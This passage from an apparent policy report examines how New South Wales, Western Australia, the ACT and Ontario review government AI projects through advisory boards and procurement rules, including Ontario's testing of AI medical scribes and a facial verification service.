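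Outsiders have few ways to enforce any of these assessments. A Texan who thinks an AI system has harmed her unlawfully can complain through the attorney general's website and ask the Department of Information Resources for an explanation, but SB 1964 doesn't give her a right to sue. The attorney general decides whether to go to court, but also normally represents state agencies there. The attorney general must report to the legislature on complaints and enforcement by 30 November of each even-numbered year.

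In Connecticut, an outsider would probably have a better chance of challenging a missing assessment than a bad one, because the act makes the assessment compulsory and the inventory records whether it took place. New York's stop clause might have given outsiders a stronger case, because it required an agency to stop once it had found bias, and courts there can order an agency to carry out a mandatory duty. But someone would have needed to see the finding first. The 2024 version would have helped by requiring that assessments go to the governor and the legislature.

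The surviving parts of the LOADinG Act have much stronger outside enforcers. They forbid public employers to use AI in ways that displace staff or take over their existing duties, and unions can bring complaints to the state's Public Employment Relations Board. The act provides no similar body for an applicant turned away by a biased chatbot. The Manhattan Institute has found no formal disputes under the act so far, although such cases often stay private for a year or more.

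## Referring a high-risk system to a review board

In New South Wales, Western Australia, the Australian Capital Territory and Ontario, a project team must send a high-risk AI system to a review board as well as assessing it themselves. The boards read what the team wrote, ask questions and recommend changes, but none of their published rules describes members testing the software.

| Board | What reaches it | Who sits on it | Force of its answer |
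|---|---|---|---|
| NSW AI Review Committee | Uses rated high or critical | Ten outsiders and two officials, with an independent chair | Advice |
| WA AI Advisory Board | Medium or high residual risk, certain sensitive uses, overseas data, central funding, or a cost above $5 million | Five outsiders and two officials, with an official as chair | Advice, with referral to department heads if needed |
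| ACT AI Advisory Group | Every project in scope | Mainly senior officials | Advice, before an official can approve the project |
| Ontario's steering committee, then its technology council | Projects that ministries submit in a Workbook | Apparently government executives | Endorsement, then approval |

### The New South Wales committee

An NSW agency refers a system by emailing its completed assessment to the AI Secretariat, which coordinates the reviews. For the application chatbot, the committee would receive the 16 answers, the risk tier, the list of compulsory checks and, if the team chose to do the deep dive, any further risks it found. Digital NSW doesn't tell agencies to attach the privacy and security reviews, although the committee would presumably want to read them.

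When the committee was set up, Ian Oppermann, the NSW Government's chief data scientist, was to chair eight people who would advise on AI and help develop the first framework, according to iTnews' *NSW govt calls on AI experts to join new committee*. Santow became the first independent chair on 3 September 2025, when the government also appointed seven new members. InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office* put the total membership at 16.

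Digital NSW now lists 12 members. The ten outsiders include a data ethicist, a cyber security specialist, an insurance company's privacy chief and the head of a nonprofit institute that researches AI safety. Three of the ten work at the University of Technology Sydney, where Santow and another member run the same institute.

The two officials know government systems well, but both are close to the work the committee reviews. Laura Christie runs Digital NSW, which writes the AI rules and delivers technology for the whole government. Rodney Smith, an assistant police commissioner, commands the force's intelligence arm and chairs its own ethics board for AI and biometrics. If the police referred a face-matching system, Smith might already have examined it on that board. Digital NSW's public account of the committee doesn't explain how members handle such conflicts.

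### Does an agency have to explain why it rejects advice?

Under the 2022 framework, the NSW Government told agencies they should document any decision not to follow a recommendation, along with their reasons. This was a fairly mild demand because agencies did not have to share the document.

Even the instruction to record reasons seems to have lapsed. Bateman's 2025 slides assign the agency's responsible officers to carry out the safeguards but don't mention recording reasons, and neither does Digital NSW's current description of the committee. According to Gliddon's summary of the August 2026 policy, agencies must refer high-risk and critical uses for advice, but the summary doesn't cover what they do with that advice.

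Officials still have to record their sign-off in the assessment workbook, and a careful agency could include its reasons. But if the chatbot misled people after an agency ignored a warning about it, an auditor might find no record of the agency's reasons. The committee might not find out either, because Digital NSW doesn't describe any duty for agencies to report back.

### Western Australia's board

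Under the WA Office of Digital Government's *AI Advisory Board Terms of Reference* (2024), outsiders hold five of the seven seats on Western Australia's board, but the chair is the chief data officer of the Department of the Premier and Cabinet. That department also wrote the AI rules. Members serve for two years. As of February 2025, one of the outsiders was Oppermann, who had since left the NSW government. According to the WA Government's *Experts appointed to Cook Government's new AI advisory board*, the government planned the first meeting for early 2025. That was about a year after it first told agencies to refer projects.

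The board can see much more than the self-assessment. The WA Government may invite an agency to provide a detailed risk assessment, the business case, the privacy impact assessment, the system's requirements and an outline of its technical design, but the invitation does not give it the power to demand these documents. The design could show, for example, that a chatbot sends applicants' details to an outside company, which might not be obvious from a list of risk ratings.

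If the team has dealt with the risks adequately, the board endorses the project by consensus. It can also endorse a project in principle, recommend further safeguards and ask the team to come back later. Four members make a quorum, so the board could endorse a project with three of the five outside members absent. The board sends its recommendations by letter to both the agency's chief executive and its AI Accountable Officer, so the chief executive can't easily claim later not to have known about them.

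The board cannot stop a project, but it can refer one to a council of directors general, who head the state's departments. The council and the minister also get a quarterly briefing on the projects reviewed and the board's recommendations. An agency that ignores the board may therefore have to explain itself to people with real influence over it. Digital NSW describes no similar route for its committee.

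The arrangement is weaker because projects can continue while they wait for the board. The board normally meets every quarter, though it can meet more often or decide matters between meetings. A team that submitted a chatbot just after a cut-off date could therefore launch it before the board had discussed it.

The WA Office of Digital Government also expects board members to look for projects that agencies should have referred but didn't. This is a good idea, because a board can't review a system it doesn't know about. But the only work expected of members between meetings is reading papers and minutes, so it isn't clear when they would search for these projects.

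### Officials reviewing officials

In the Australian Capital Territory, an executive from the government's digital division chairs the AI Advisory Group, and each directorate (department) sends a senior manager. The ACT Government adds specialists in areas such as human rights and law, plus up to four AI experts. The directorates nominate the experts, and the chair and deputy chair appoint them.

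A manager on the group may also be in charge of introducing AI in their own directorate, and the group's secretariat also leads the rollout of AI across the public service. Colleagues who are installing similar systems can give each other practical advice, but they have an incentive to be gentle, because a manager who is hard on another directorate's chatbot may later need that directorate's support.

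The group's power comes mostly from when it is consulted. A system must be submitted to the group before it is approved, so the official in charge is presumably meant to wait for the group's advice, but the ACT Government's framework doesn't require the official to follow it.

Ontario's process is the only one of the four that ends in a binding decision. The AI Executive Steering Committee, set up in December 2024, checks whether a project fits the government's AI strategy, evaluates its risks, reviews its performance measures and considers whether other ministries could use it. The Information Technology Executive Leadership Council then makes the final decision. It sets priorities for all government technology, so it can compare the chatbot with other ways to spend the money.

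This is not an independent review, despite the power to refuse. The Auditor General of Ontario mentions no outside members on either body, and the steering committee is also supposed to help the responsible ministry carry out its AI mandate, which includes expanding the government's use of AI. The answers to some of the committee's questions could support opposite decisions. For example, a chatbot that 20 ministries could reuse is a better investment than one built for a single office, but any fault in it would affect 20 services.

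### Who should sit on a board

Outside experts can criticise a project without worrying about promotion, and they may have skills that a small government can't afford to employ full time. But they work on the board part time and depend on what the agency shows them. Some also have business interests, and a member who advises technology companies could learn something useful about a competitor's product. Western Australia requires members to declare conflicts of interest and leave the discussion, but they still receive the papers unless the chair decides otherwise.

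Officials are better at spotting safeguards that busy staff won't keep up. If the chatbot's team promises that staff will read every conversation, someone who has run a call centre will know whether that is realistic. Officials can also take good ideas back to their own departments. The current NSW mix, with an outside chair and a large outside majority, looks like the best of the four on paper, provided the two officials step aside when the board reviews their own organisations' projects.

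### Why $5 million is a poor measure of risk

One of the original triggers for review in NSW was a cost threshold of $5 million, which Christie told a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 was "kind of the appropriate level" at which to begin scrutiny. The figure came from the state's existing gateway process for technology investments, according to the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024). It was therefore convenient for controlling spending but was not derived from the harm that AI can do.

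A cost threshold does have advantages. Anyone can check a project's budget, whereas a risk rating depends on the team's own judgement. Teams also have to request funding for large projects early. Jessica Ho, the state's director of ICT assurance, argued in Digital NSW's *What's new in the Digital Assurance Framework and AI Assessment Framework* that combining the AI and investment checks lets officials consider whether AI is suitable before they start building.

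A cost threshold can miss high-risk systems because the price of software depends on how hard it is to make and how many people use it, not on how it affects the people it is used to assess. Suppose an agency pays $200,000 for a tool that screens 50,000 benefit claims a year and wrongly rejects 2% of them. Each year, 1,000 people would lose money they are owed, but the project would cost only a twenty-fifth of the threshold. A $20 million system for scheduling train repairs would exceed the threshold, even though it might never make a decision about a passenger.

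AI that a supplier adds to an existing product may have no visible price. Subscriptions are also hard to assess, because Western Australia's terms of reference don't specify the period over which agencies should count the total cost. An agency that pays $900,000 a year for a chatbot will not have spent $5 million until the sixth year.

At the NSW inquiry, Abigail Boyd, a member of parliament, said police officials had told her that they had not tested a facial recognition technology for bias. She asked whether the police could have assessed it themselves and "ticked it off" as not risky. The NSW Department of Customer Service suggested that she ask the police. If the technology fell below the cost threshold, its referral to the review board would have depended on the police's own rating of the remaining risk.

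NSW has since largely separated risk from cost. A system's risk tier determines whether it goes to the committee. If a project has a budget above $5 million or money from the Digital Restart Fund, it gets additional central oversight, and officials confirm that the agency has followed the AI assessment rules (Apolitical describes the same arrangement). The benefit tool would go to the committee despite its low cost if it were rated high-risk. The train scheduler would get a compliance check without going to the committee.

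People still confuse assessing a system with referring it to a review board. InnovationAus reported in September 2025 that agencies had to assess only custom-built projects worth more than $5 million, but Digital NSW sets no such minimum. Western Australia avoids the worst of this confusion by treating cost as an extra reason for review, so a low price never exempts a risky project.

### Advice or a veto

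The main argument for having boards advise rather than approve is that it keeps responsibility with the head of the agency, who answers to a minister for the service. If a board had approved a chatbot that later failed, the agency head and the board could each blame the other. A board that sees a project once or twice also knows much less about it than the people running it. Refusing or delaying a project can also do harm. If a committee delays a good tool for detecting sepsis, patients may die, and its members would not have to explain the delay to the patients' families.

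The argument for a veto is that advice works best on agencies already inclined to be careful. A team trying to meet a minister's launch date can ignore the committee's advice. Advisory boards can still influence projects, however. Brookes reported that all the projects the NSW committee passed in its first year needed changes.

There are several options between the two. New South Wales used to ask for written reasons, Western Australia can take a dispute to department heads, and the Australian Capital Territory requires submission before approval. A government that did all three would make an agency wait for the advice, answer it in writing and defend any refusal to its superiors. The agency would still make the decision, but it would find a serious warning quite uncomfortable to ignore.

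### Secrecy

The public sees little of what these boards advise. In Western Australia, nobody may release views, documents or information from the board without the chair's explicit agreement. In NSW, iTnews had to use freedom of information laws to find out how many projects the committee had reviewed. The ACT Government may publish a shortened register of its AI projects, including the main ethical issues that each team considered, but it doesn't promise to include the advisory group's comments. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) has promised to publish the terms of reference for its new federal committee and a communiqué after meetings.

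Some secrecy is reasonable. Suppliers will not describe how their products work if competitors can read the minutes, and a list of a chatbot's security flaws would help attackers. Members may also speak more bluntly in private. But secrecy also means that an agency can reject advice without political consequences, and that agencies building chatbots cannot learn from earlier reviews.

A government could meet most of these concerns by waiting until launch to publish the advice and the agency's reply, with security details and trade secrets removed. Anyone the chatbot had wrongly turned away could then find out whether the experts had warned about it.

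## How often review changes or stops a project

The New South Wales committee has the longest record of the four boards because it began work in 2021. In its first year it passed a dozen assessments of high-risk or expensive projects, all after changes, according to Brookes. Documents that iTnews obtained under freedom of information laws show 14 external reviews in the first year and a half of the state's compulsory scheme. These figures suggest that the committee often changes projects and seldom stops them, but the numbers are small and leave out some possible outcomes.

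Brookes counted a dozen assessments that passed, which leaves out any project that the committee advised against or that an agency abandoned during the review. iTnews counted 14 projects that went to review. If both periods began in March 2022, when the scheme took effect, and the dozen are among the 14, then at most two projects failed to pass. But the periods may not match, because the committee is older than the scheme.

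The committee might be fairly strict even if it stopped none of the 14 projects. A committee that stops one project in ten on average has about a 23% chance of stopping none of 14, and one that stops one in five has about a 4% chance.

### The possible outcomes

A useful count would separate at least six outcomes, shown here for the application chatbot:

| Outcome | What happens to the chatbot |
|---|---|
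| Passed | The board has no objection, and the agency launches the chatbot as designed |
| Passed with conditions | The board supports the launch if the agency makes certain changes |
| Deferred | The board wants more evidence, such as test results, before it decides what to advise |
| Withdrawn | The agency drops the chatbot before launch |
| Refused | A body with the power to approve projects turns the chatbot down |
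| Shut down after launch | The agency switches the chatbot off after the public has started using it |

The NSW and Western Australian boards only advise, so their refusal rate will always be zero. To learn whether such a board influences projects, a government also has to count the projects that agencies launched against the board's advice.

At a NSW Parliament hearing in March 2024, Abigail Boyd asked officials whether the government had turned down any use of AI for not being ethical enough. Laura Christie, who had only recently taken over the framework, said she could not speak about particular cases. She was "sure there have been examples" of agencies deciding for themselves that a use was inappropriate, but she didn't give one. Jessica Ho then listed the kinds of risk in projects that came to the committee, but didn't name a project or give a number. Their answers don't show whether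 the committee had ever advised an agency to drop a project.

### Small conditions and redesigns

"Needed changes" could mean anything from a small condition to a redesign. For the chatbot, a small condition might be a notice telling applicants they are talking to a machine. A redesign would change what the chatbot does, what data it uses or who makes the decision, for example by preventing it from telling people whether they qualify.

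Ho's list covered data quality, data security, compliance with legislation, the use of personal information, rights over the data, and what people could do if the AI didn't work. Most of these can lead to either kind of change. A security problem might require only a new password rule, or it might require moving the whole system to another supplier. A legal problem can be the most serious, since the agency may have to wait for parliament to change the law.

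The facial matching project that speeds up working-with-children checks was among those that passed after changes. A small change might be clearer instructions for taking the photograph. Having a trained official look at every failed match would cost much more and would slow down a project meant to save time. Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of change the committee asked for because, as Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Brave New and Inaccurate World of Artificial Intelligence Policing* points out, it does not publish its reports.

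The Audit Office of NSW describes the state's seatbelt cameras as one of the first projects to go to the committee. Software looks for possible offences in photographs of passing cars, and at least three people must agree before a driver gets a fine. Most images never reach a human. The system promptly deletes those that show no offence and crops the rest to the relevant part. Parliament amended the law in 2023, and automated enforcement began in July 2024.

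Some of these safeguards are substantial, particularly the three human checks, but the auditors don't say which, if any, the committee asked for. Transport for NSW already ran cameras that detect drivers using phones, and it worked out the privacy controls with its own lawyers and the state's Privacy Commissioner. Measuring the committee's influence would require comparing the design it received with the one the department launched.

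### A warning about a police tool

In November 2021 the committee discussed Microsoft Insights, which the NSW Police Force used to turn speech into text, join separate videos and identify objects in security camera footage. Members worried that the software could pick out people as suspects because they spent time in high-crime areas. Sydney Criminal Lawyers, a law firm that often criticises the police, later wrote that the force was still using it.

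Accounts of the committee's conclusion differ in strength. The original news report, The Saturday Paper's *NSW Police Force’s use of AI raised watchdog concerns*, describes a warning that using the tool could bias investigations and crime prevention. Digital Rights Watch's *Transparency is not a luxury in police AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the committee found the system neither fair nor accurate. The newspaper's version is probably safer because it better fits the law firm's description of the committee raising concerns.

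In either version, the project seems to have gone ahead despite serious doubts. The police may have added safeguards in response, so their continued use of the tool doesn't prove that they ignored the committee. The meeting took place four months before the compulsory scheme began, so this review may not be one of the 14.

The police did shut down another programme that used AI, the Suspect Target Management Plan. It was a secret list of people whom officers expected to commit crimes, and those on it could face extra surveillance and searches. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' summary of the newspaper report, the police started using AI in November 2020 to find people who might belong on the list. By 2022, 71% of the young people on it identified as Indigenous. The police ended the whole programme in late 2023, after the Aboriginal Legal Service and others complained that officers were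 harassing Indigenous children as young as ten. The closure seems to be mostly due to outside critics, and a count of the committee's decisions would not include it.

### Fourteen reviews and 275 systems

In the article that reported the 14 reviews, iTnews also mentioned the 275 systems on the NSW Ombudsman's list. Dividing one by the other gives about 5%, which makes it sound as if 95% of the government's systems escaped review. Other available totals give different percentages:

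| Total compared with the 14 reviews | Number | Percentage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems on the Ombudsman's list | 275 | 5.1% | Includes council systems and systems without AI |
| State systems on the Ombudsman's list | 198 | 7.1% | Still includes systems without AI |
| AI tools that auditors found at large agencies in 2025 | 357 | 3.9% | Later date, and includes tools for office work and cyber security |

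None of these percentages measures the share of systems that were reviewed. The 14 projects reached the committee over 18 months. The Ombudsman's list, as iTnews explained, covers systems already in use, some for many years, and projects due to start within three years. A project planned for 2026 could not have been ready for review in 2023. The list also includes councils' systems, and the framework was not compulsory for councils.

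It is unclear whether the total should include older state systems. The Department of Customer Service told the NSW Parliament in written answers in April 2024 that the NSW framework applied to systems already in use, although the framework was supposedly not retrospective.

The right total for comparison would be the number of projects that met a condition for referral during those 18 months. If 20 projects did, the committee saw 70% of them. If 140 did, it saw only 10%, which would be a serious problem for the scheme.

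In 2024 the government probably didn't know how often review changed or stopped a project. Christie told the parliamentary hearing that combining the AI checks with the checks on technology spending would give her department "a much better view" of how agencies used AI. Paul Miller, the Ombudsman, said at the same hearing that even department heads did not know about all the automated systems in their own organisations. Officials at quite a low level often decided to introduce one, and few of these decisions went to a minister.

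The Audit Office reported in 2026 that agencies had completed the state's AI assessment for 13 of the 15 AI projects it examined, ten of which cost less than $5 million. The other two systems were older than the framework. These findings are a little more reassuring, because they suggest that agencies usually assess the projects they know about. But the auditors don't say how many of the 13 went to the committee, or whether they agreed with the risk ratings that kept the others from going to it.

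### Why a board might stop very few projects

The committee may stop few projects because agencies propose sensible ones. The first dozen all needed changes, but most faults in a chatbot can be fixed without cancelling the project. If the committee gets the faults fixed, a low stop rate is a good result.

Researchers at Monash University estimated that the seatbelt cameras would prevent 17 to 26 deaths over five years. If that estimate is right, an overly cautious committee that delayed the cameras by a year would have led to roughly three to five more deaths.

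Agencies may also drop their worst ideas before a board sees them. Christie's belief that some had decided against using AI is plausible, because a self-assessment can show a team that its project is a bad idea. Other teams may never propose a project because they expect a difficult review. A board's figures would not include either kind of project. Discouraging projects this way is useful if it prevents a careless plan to score benefit claimants, but harmful if it keeps a hospital from trying a good tool for detecting sepsis.

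Another explanation is that boards have too little power. Members who know that an agency can ignore them may prefer to ask for modest changes that it will accept. The NSW committee also lacked the support of a legal duty to stop using biased systems, like the one New York enacted and then repealed. The police tool is the best evidence for this, but it is a single case and predates the compulsory scheme.

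The most dangerous systems may also never reach the board. In New South Wales, officials described the referral rule in two ways. Daniel Roelink of the Department of Customer Service told the parliamentary hearing that agencies were "recommended" to go to the committee if a risk above the middle level remained. The department's written answers said that they "must" go if the risk was midrange or higher. Given this inconsistency, some agencies may well have thought that they didn't need to refer a midrange chatbot.

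Staff can also use AI without telling anyone who would know about the rule. Employees at the state's Housing Development Authority prepared reports with an unapproved AI tool, and managers could not have referred this use because they didn't know about it. iTnews' *NSW Housing Development Authority largely cleared on shadow AI use* reports that a government review found a low risk that the tool had caused errors in planning approvals.

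I give the most weight to missing referrals because they would distort every other figure, but there is too little evidence to rank these explanations with much confidence.

### What to count

New South Wales could test for missing referrals by having outsiders re-rate a random sample of the projects that agencies did not send to the committee. If agencies rated 400 projects below the threshold in a year, and the outsiders found that 10 out of a sample of 100 should have gone to review, there would be about 40 missing referrals in total, and probably between 20 and 70. Even 20 would be more than the committee reviewed in its first 18 months.

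Withdrawals should now be easier to count, because agencies have to register a system before they assess it. A central agency could count the systems that were registered but never launched and ask why, since some projects will have run out of money or failed for technical reasons. Projects that nobody proposed are much harder to find. Confidential interviews with project teams might help, although officials are more likely to mention a good idea that the rules discouraged than a bad one.

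The committee could find out whether agencies follow advice by recording each recommendation and checking a year later what the agency had done. It should record small conditions separately from redesigns. Otherwise, an agency that accepted nine changes to its chatbot's wording but rejected an important redesign would have a 90% acceptance rate.

Complaints are a poor substitute for these checks. Miller pointed out at the hearing that people can't see bias in a system from their own case, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the system is fair. An applicant whom the chatbot wrongly turns away may assume she didn't qualify.

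### Comparing years and governments

Changes to the rules will make it difficult to compare the NSW figures over time. The higher threshold of 2024 should have reduced referrals, while the 2026 tool should increase them by rating more chatbots as high-risk. A rise in referrals after January 2026 would therefore not show that agencies' projects had become more dangerous.

The figures will also mostly cover new systems. Agencies won't have to reassess an existing one under the 2026 framework unless its scope, risk or features have changed a lot, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. Christie said in March 2024 that the government was reappointing the committee, and most of the new members arrived in September 2025. A low number of reviews between those dates could just as easily be due to a lack of meetings as a lack of risky projects.

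Comparisons between governments are even less reliable. Western Australia's broader scheme should have led to more reviews than the NSW one, and the board's quarterly briefings mean the government must at least have a running total. The Australian Capital Territory's group also sees harmless projects, so it would probably stop a smaller share than the NSW committee even if both applied the same standard.

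A refusal by Ontario's technology council would be binding, but the council could turn down a safe chatbot because it preferred to replace an old payroll system. In Connecticut, agency heads would have to provide a comparable count of refusals. California's inventory lists one hiring trial that a university discontinued, but a trial can end for many reasons besides risk.

The Audit Office of NSW's work programme for 2026 to 2029 includes a full performance audit of agencies' use of AI. The auditors could compare the committee's advice with the systems that agencies launched, and examine the assessments that never reached the committee.

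## Testing suppliers' AI systems before buying them

A review board mostly reads what an agency writes about a system, and the agency often gets its information from the supplier. The Auditor General of Ontario listed six key AI systems in the provincial government in September 2025, all supplied by outside companies. A ministry can promise in its assessment that a product is accurate and fair, but the purchasing rules determine whether the supplier must prove it.

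In the May 2026 report, the auditor looked closely at two purchases. One was for AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's notes. The other was the Document Verification Service, which uses facial recognition to confirm people's identities online. In both cases, officials already had test results that gave them good reason to ask for more testing.

### How Ontario scored the AI scribes

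Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the AI Scribe competition in consultation with the health ministry, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. The winners joined a list of approved suppliers that took effect in April 2025 and runs for three years. Doctors can choose from the list or buy a scribe elsewhere.

In the first stage, suppliers declared that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. In the second stage, evaluators scored the suppliers that had made these declarations out of 530 points. The pass mark was 371, or 70%.

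| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
| Security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Note formats and transcription features | 47 | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Outside security audit report | 20 | 7 |
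| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

A supplier's presence in Ontario counted for almost eight times as much as the accuracy of its notes. Because no criterion had its own minimum score, a supplier could score zero for security controls (63 points), accuracy (20) and bias (10), get full marks for everything else, and pass easily with 437 points.

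The 63 points understate the problem because the auditor's main table lists the audit report and the threat and privacy assessments separately from security. The full criteria, in an appendix, count them as part of security, which brings the total to 93 points. A supplier that scored zero for security, accuracy and bias could still reach 407 points.

This is an extreme case, because the supplier would need 91% of the remaining points to pass. If the average approved supplier had lost all its points for security, accuracy and bias, it would have scored 332 points and failed. But it would still have passed, with 377 points, if it had scored zero for accuracy, bias, the audit report and the threat and privacy assessments.

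The scoring rules came much closer to requiring an Ontario connection than to requiring accurate notes. The criteria other than presence in Ontario add up to exactly 371 points, so a supplier with no points for local presence needed a perfect score on everything else. A supplier with no points for accuracy could still lose many points elsewhere. The rules did not shut out foreign companies, because local partnerships also earned points.

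### The two simulated consultations

Supply Ontario tested accuracy by sending every supplier the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The suppliers ran the recordings through their software and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then evaluated. The 20 scribes that Supply Ontario went on to approve had these results:

- Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test or a statement that there were "no masses found".
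- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both.

Every approved scribe made at least one of these mistakes. The invented finding about masses is especially worrying because another doctor might think someone had examined the patient and ruled out a tumour.

However, the percentages are not error rates for real consultations. If one recording contained a drug name that was hard to hear, many scribes could have got the same word wrong. Two recordings are also too few to tell good scribes from bad ones, because a scribe that makes a serious mistake in one consultation out of five has a 64% chance of making none in two.

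The suppliers produced their notes offline, with no evaluator watching, and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes. They could have run each recording through their systems several times and submitted the best note. A scribe that makes a serious mistake in half its notes has a 97% chance of producing at least one note without one in five attempts. The auditor did not report that any supplier did this, but if some did, their products were worse than the results suggest.

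In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), health consultant Will Falk objected that the audit described products from 2024 and did not look at current use. He said every serious user assumes that a doctor will review the notes. In CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for government purchasing, stressed that the errors had occurred in testing and that doctors make the final decisions.

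The products have surely improved since then, which is a good reason to test the current versions. Doctors can also catch errors by reviewing the notes. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) describes a geriatrician whose scribe wrote that a patient abstained from alcohol, when the patient actually had two drinks a week. He corrected the note immediately, but a busier doctor might easily have missed such a plausible mistake. Supply Ontario did not require the software to make doctors confirm that they had checked each note.

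The health minister's office said about 5,000 Ontario physicians were using scribes and that it knew of no reports of harm to patients. That is somewhat reassuring, but a wrong note can stay in a patient's record for years before anyone relies on it.

### Declarations instead of evidence

Eleven of the 20 approved suppliers provided no third-party security report, and five left out their threat and privacy assessments, although all 20 declared that they had the necessary documents. For the security report, Supply Ontario accepted either a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, or certification under the ISO 27001 or HITRUST security standards.

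The bid rules let suppliers give a date by which they would provide security documents, which may explain some of the gaps. But Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the web page for the approved list, says suppliers "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". A doctor who read this would reasonably think that every supplier had provided one. Supply Ontario also publishes supplier profiles, which read like advertisements and give no test scores. One mentions "SOC 2 readiness", which usually means a company is preparing for an audit.

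When a supplier did provide a SOC 2 report, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether the outside auditor had noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. They also took the suppliers' word that patient data stayed in Canada. They asked suppliers to describe their controls for bias but did not ask for test results, even though an AI scribe might misunderstand a patient with an unfamiliar accent.

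Journalists later found problems with one approved product, ADGScribe. Giancola and Vescera report in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website* that the product's site carried praise from two doctors who were not registered to practise anywhere in Canada. The doctors' photographs appeared elsewhere online under different names, and the phone number on the site was invalid. The company did not answer the reporters' questions. A buyer could make the same checks in a day or two, although the findings do not show that the software writes bad notes.

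*If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn*, a Healthy Debate article by two family doctors who research health technology, argues that the reliance on suppliers' own claims was a more important finding than the invented content. This is probably right, because the accuracy test did reveal errors, even though it was small and easy to cheat, while a buyer cannot tell from a signed declaration alone whether it is true.

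### A facial recognition test on 214 people

Interac, a Canadian payments company, supplies the Document Verification Service. To register for online services, a person will take a live video of themselves smiling or moving their face. The software checks that the video shows a real person and matches the face. Ontario expects to use the service later for access to social assistance and health programmes.

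Ontario's AI directive requires ministries to choose products that suppliers have trained and tested on representative data. The ministry had two test reports from the supplier. The first, from November 2022, was based on 214 people, a group described in the report as "too small" and not diverse enough. The second, from February 2023, covered a test of the software's ability to detect fake faces, which included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

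Both reports are older than the December 2024 directive. That may explain why the tests did not meet its requirements, but not why the ministry had no plan for better tests when the audit ended in November 2025.

A test on 214 people might give a rough idea of how often the software fails overall. It can't show that the software works equally well for everyone, because each smaller group contains too few people. Suppose that 5% of the participants, or about 11 people, belong to a particular ethnic group, and that the software accepts all 11. Its failure rate for this group appears to be zero. But if it really failed 24% of the time, it would still accept all 11 about once in every 20 such tests:

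(1 − 0.24)^11 ≈ 0.05

By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 24% for that group. The same calculation for groups of other sizes gives these results:

| People tested, all accepted | Highest failure rate the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 107 | 2.8% |
| 214 | 1.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

When a larger group has no failures, dividing three by the number of people tested gives roughly the highest likely failure rate. To show that the software fails less than 1% of the time for a group, a supplier needs to test about 300 people from that group without a failure, which is more people than the whole 2022 test included.

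Comparing rejection rates between groups requires even more people. If the software rejected 2% of one group and 6% of another, a test would need about 375 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the same 11 people repeatedly would show more about how the software handles those 11 faces, but little about how it handles the rest of the group.

The buyer should also ask how often the software accepts impostors. A supplier can reduce wrongful rejections by making the face match less strict, but this lets more impostors through. A low rejection rate therefore means little unless the supplier reports both kinds of error at the setting the government will use.

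### The replies and what has changed

The auditor made recommendations to Supply Ontario about the scribes and to the ministry about facial recognition.

| Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy | Supply Ontario disagreed |
| Set minimum scores for these criteria | Agreed, for future AI purchases |
| Obtain outside security reports every year and with every software bid | Put yearly SOC 2 Type 2 reports into all current scribe contracts; will assess whether to make reports mandatory in bids "where feasible" |
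| Require evidence of bias testing, or test for bias itself | Agreed to require suppliers' results in future |
| Require live demonstrations | Agreed, but promised only to "consider" them |
| Make doctors confirm in the software that they have reviewed each note | Will work with suppliers on whether this is feasible in future purchases |
| Check that suppliers' tests represent Ontario's population | The ministry agreed, and reported a phased launch with more diverse test users |

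Supply Ontario defended its weights by arguing that the mandatory first-stage criteria also covered security, privacy, bias and accuracy. A mandatory requirement doesn't need many points if someone checks that suppliers meet it, but at that stage suppliers only had to declare that they did.

Minimum scores would do more good than different weights. If Supply Ontario doubled the points for accuracy, a supplier could still make up for bad notes with a good contract and an Ontario office. Requiring at least 15 out of 20 for accuracy would prevent this. The approved suppliers averaged 12, so a minimum of 15 would probably have excluded many of them. Supply Ontario replied that the new minimums will emphasise security and privacy controls, but did not mention accuracy or bias.

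Most of the promises also apply only to future purchases. When Supply Ontario (2026) reopened the scribe competition in January, it accepted bids only from new suppliers, so those already on the list did not have to compete again. The list has since grown to 29. France Gélinas, an opposition politician, told Giancola and Vescera that the government should restart the process and make every supplier reapply. Retesting the approved products instead would be less disruptive for doctors who already use them and would address Falk's complaint that the results are out of date.

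The ministry says it will also offer people who don't use the Document Verification Service other ways to get services, such as going in person. This safeguard is worthwhile, but it would do little for someone who lives far from an office, and it doesn't show whether the software treats groups equally. The auditor has not verified the ministry's account. Her office normally follows up on recommendations after two and five years, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), which summarises a meeting where she spoke. So the first follow-up may come after the service has launched.

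### Tests a buyer should demand

An agency buying the application chatbot could avoid most of these problems by putting six requirements in its bid rules:

1. **A live test on new questions.** The agency writes the questions, keeps them secret until the test, and watches the chatbot answer. The supplier then can't adjust the product to the questions or pick the best of several answers.
2. **Enough questions.** If the chatbot answers 300 realistic questions without a serious error, its rate of serious errors on similar questions is probably below 1%. The agency should ask some questions several times, because generative AI can give different answers to the same one.
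3. **Results for each group.** The supplier reports error rates for groups such as older people and those who are new to English, along with the number of people or conversations in each group.
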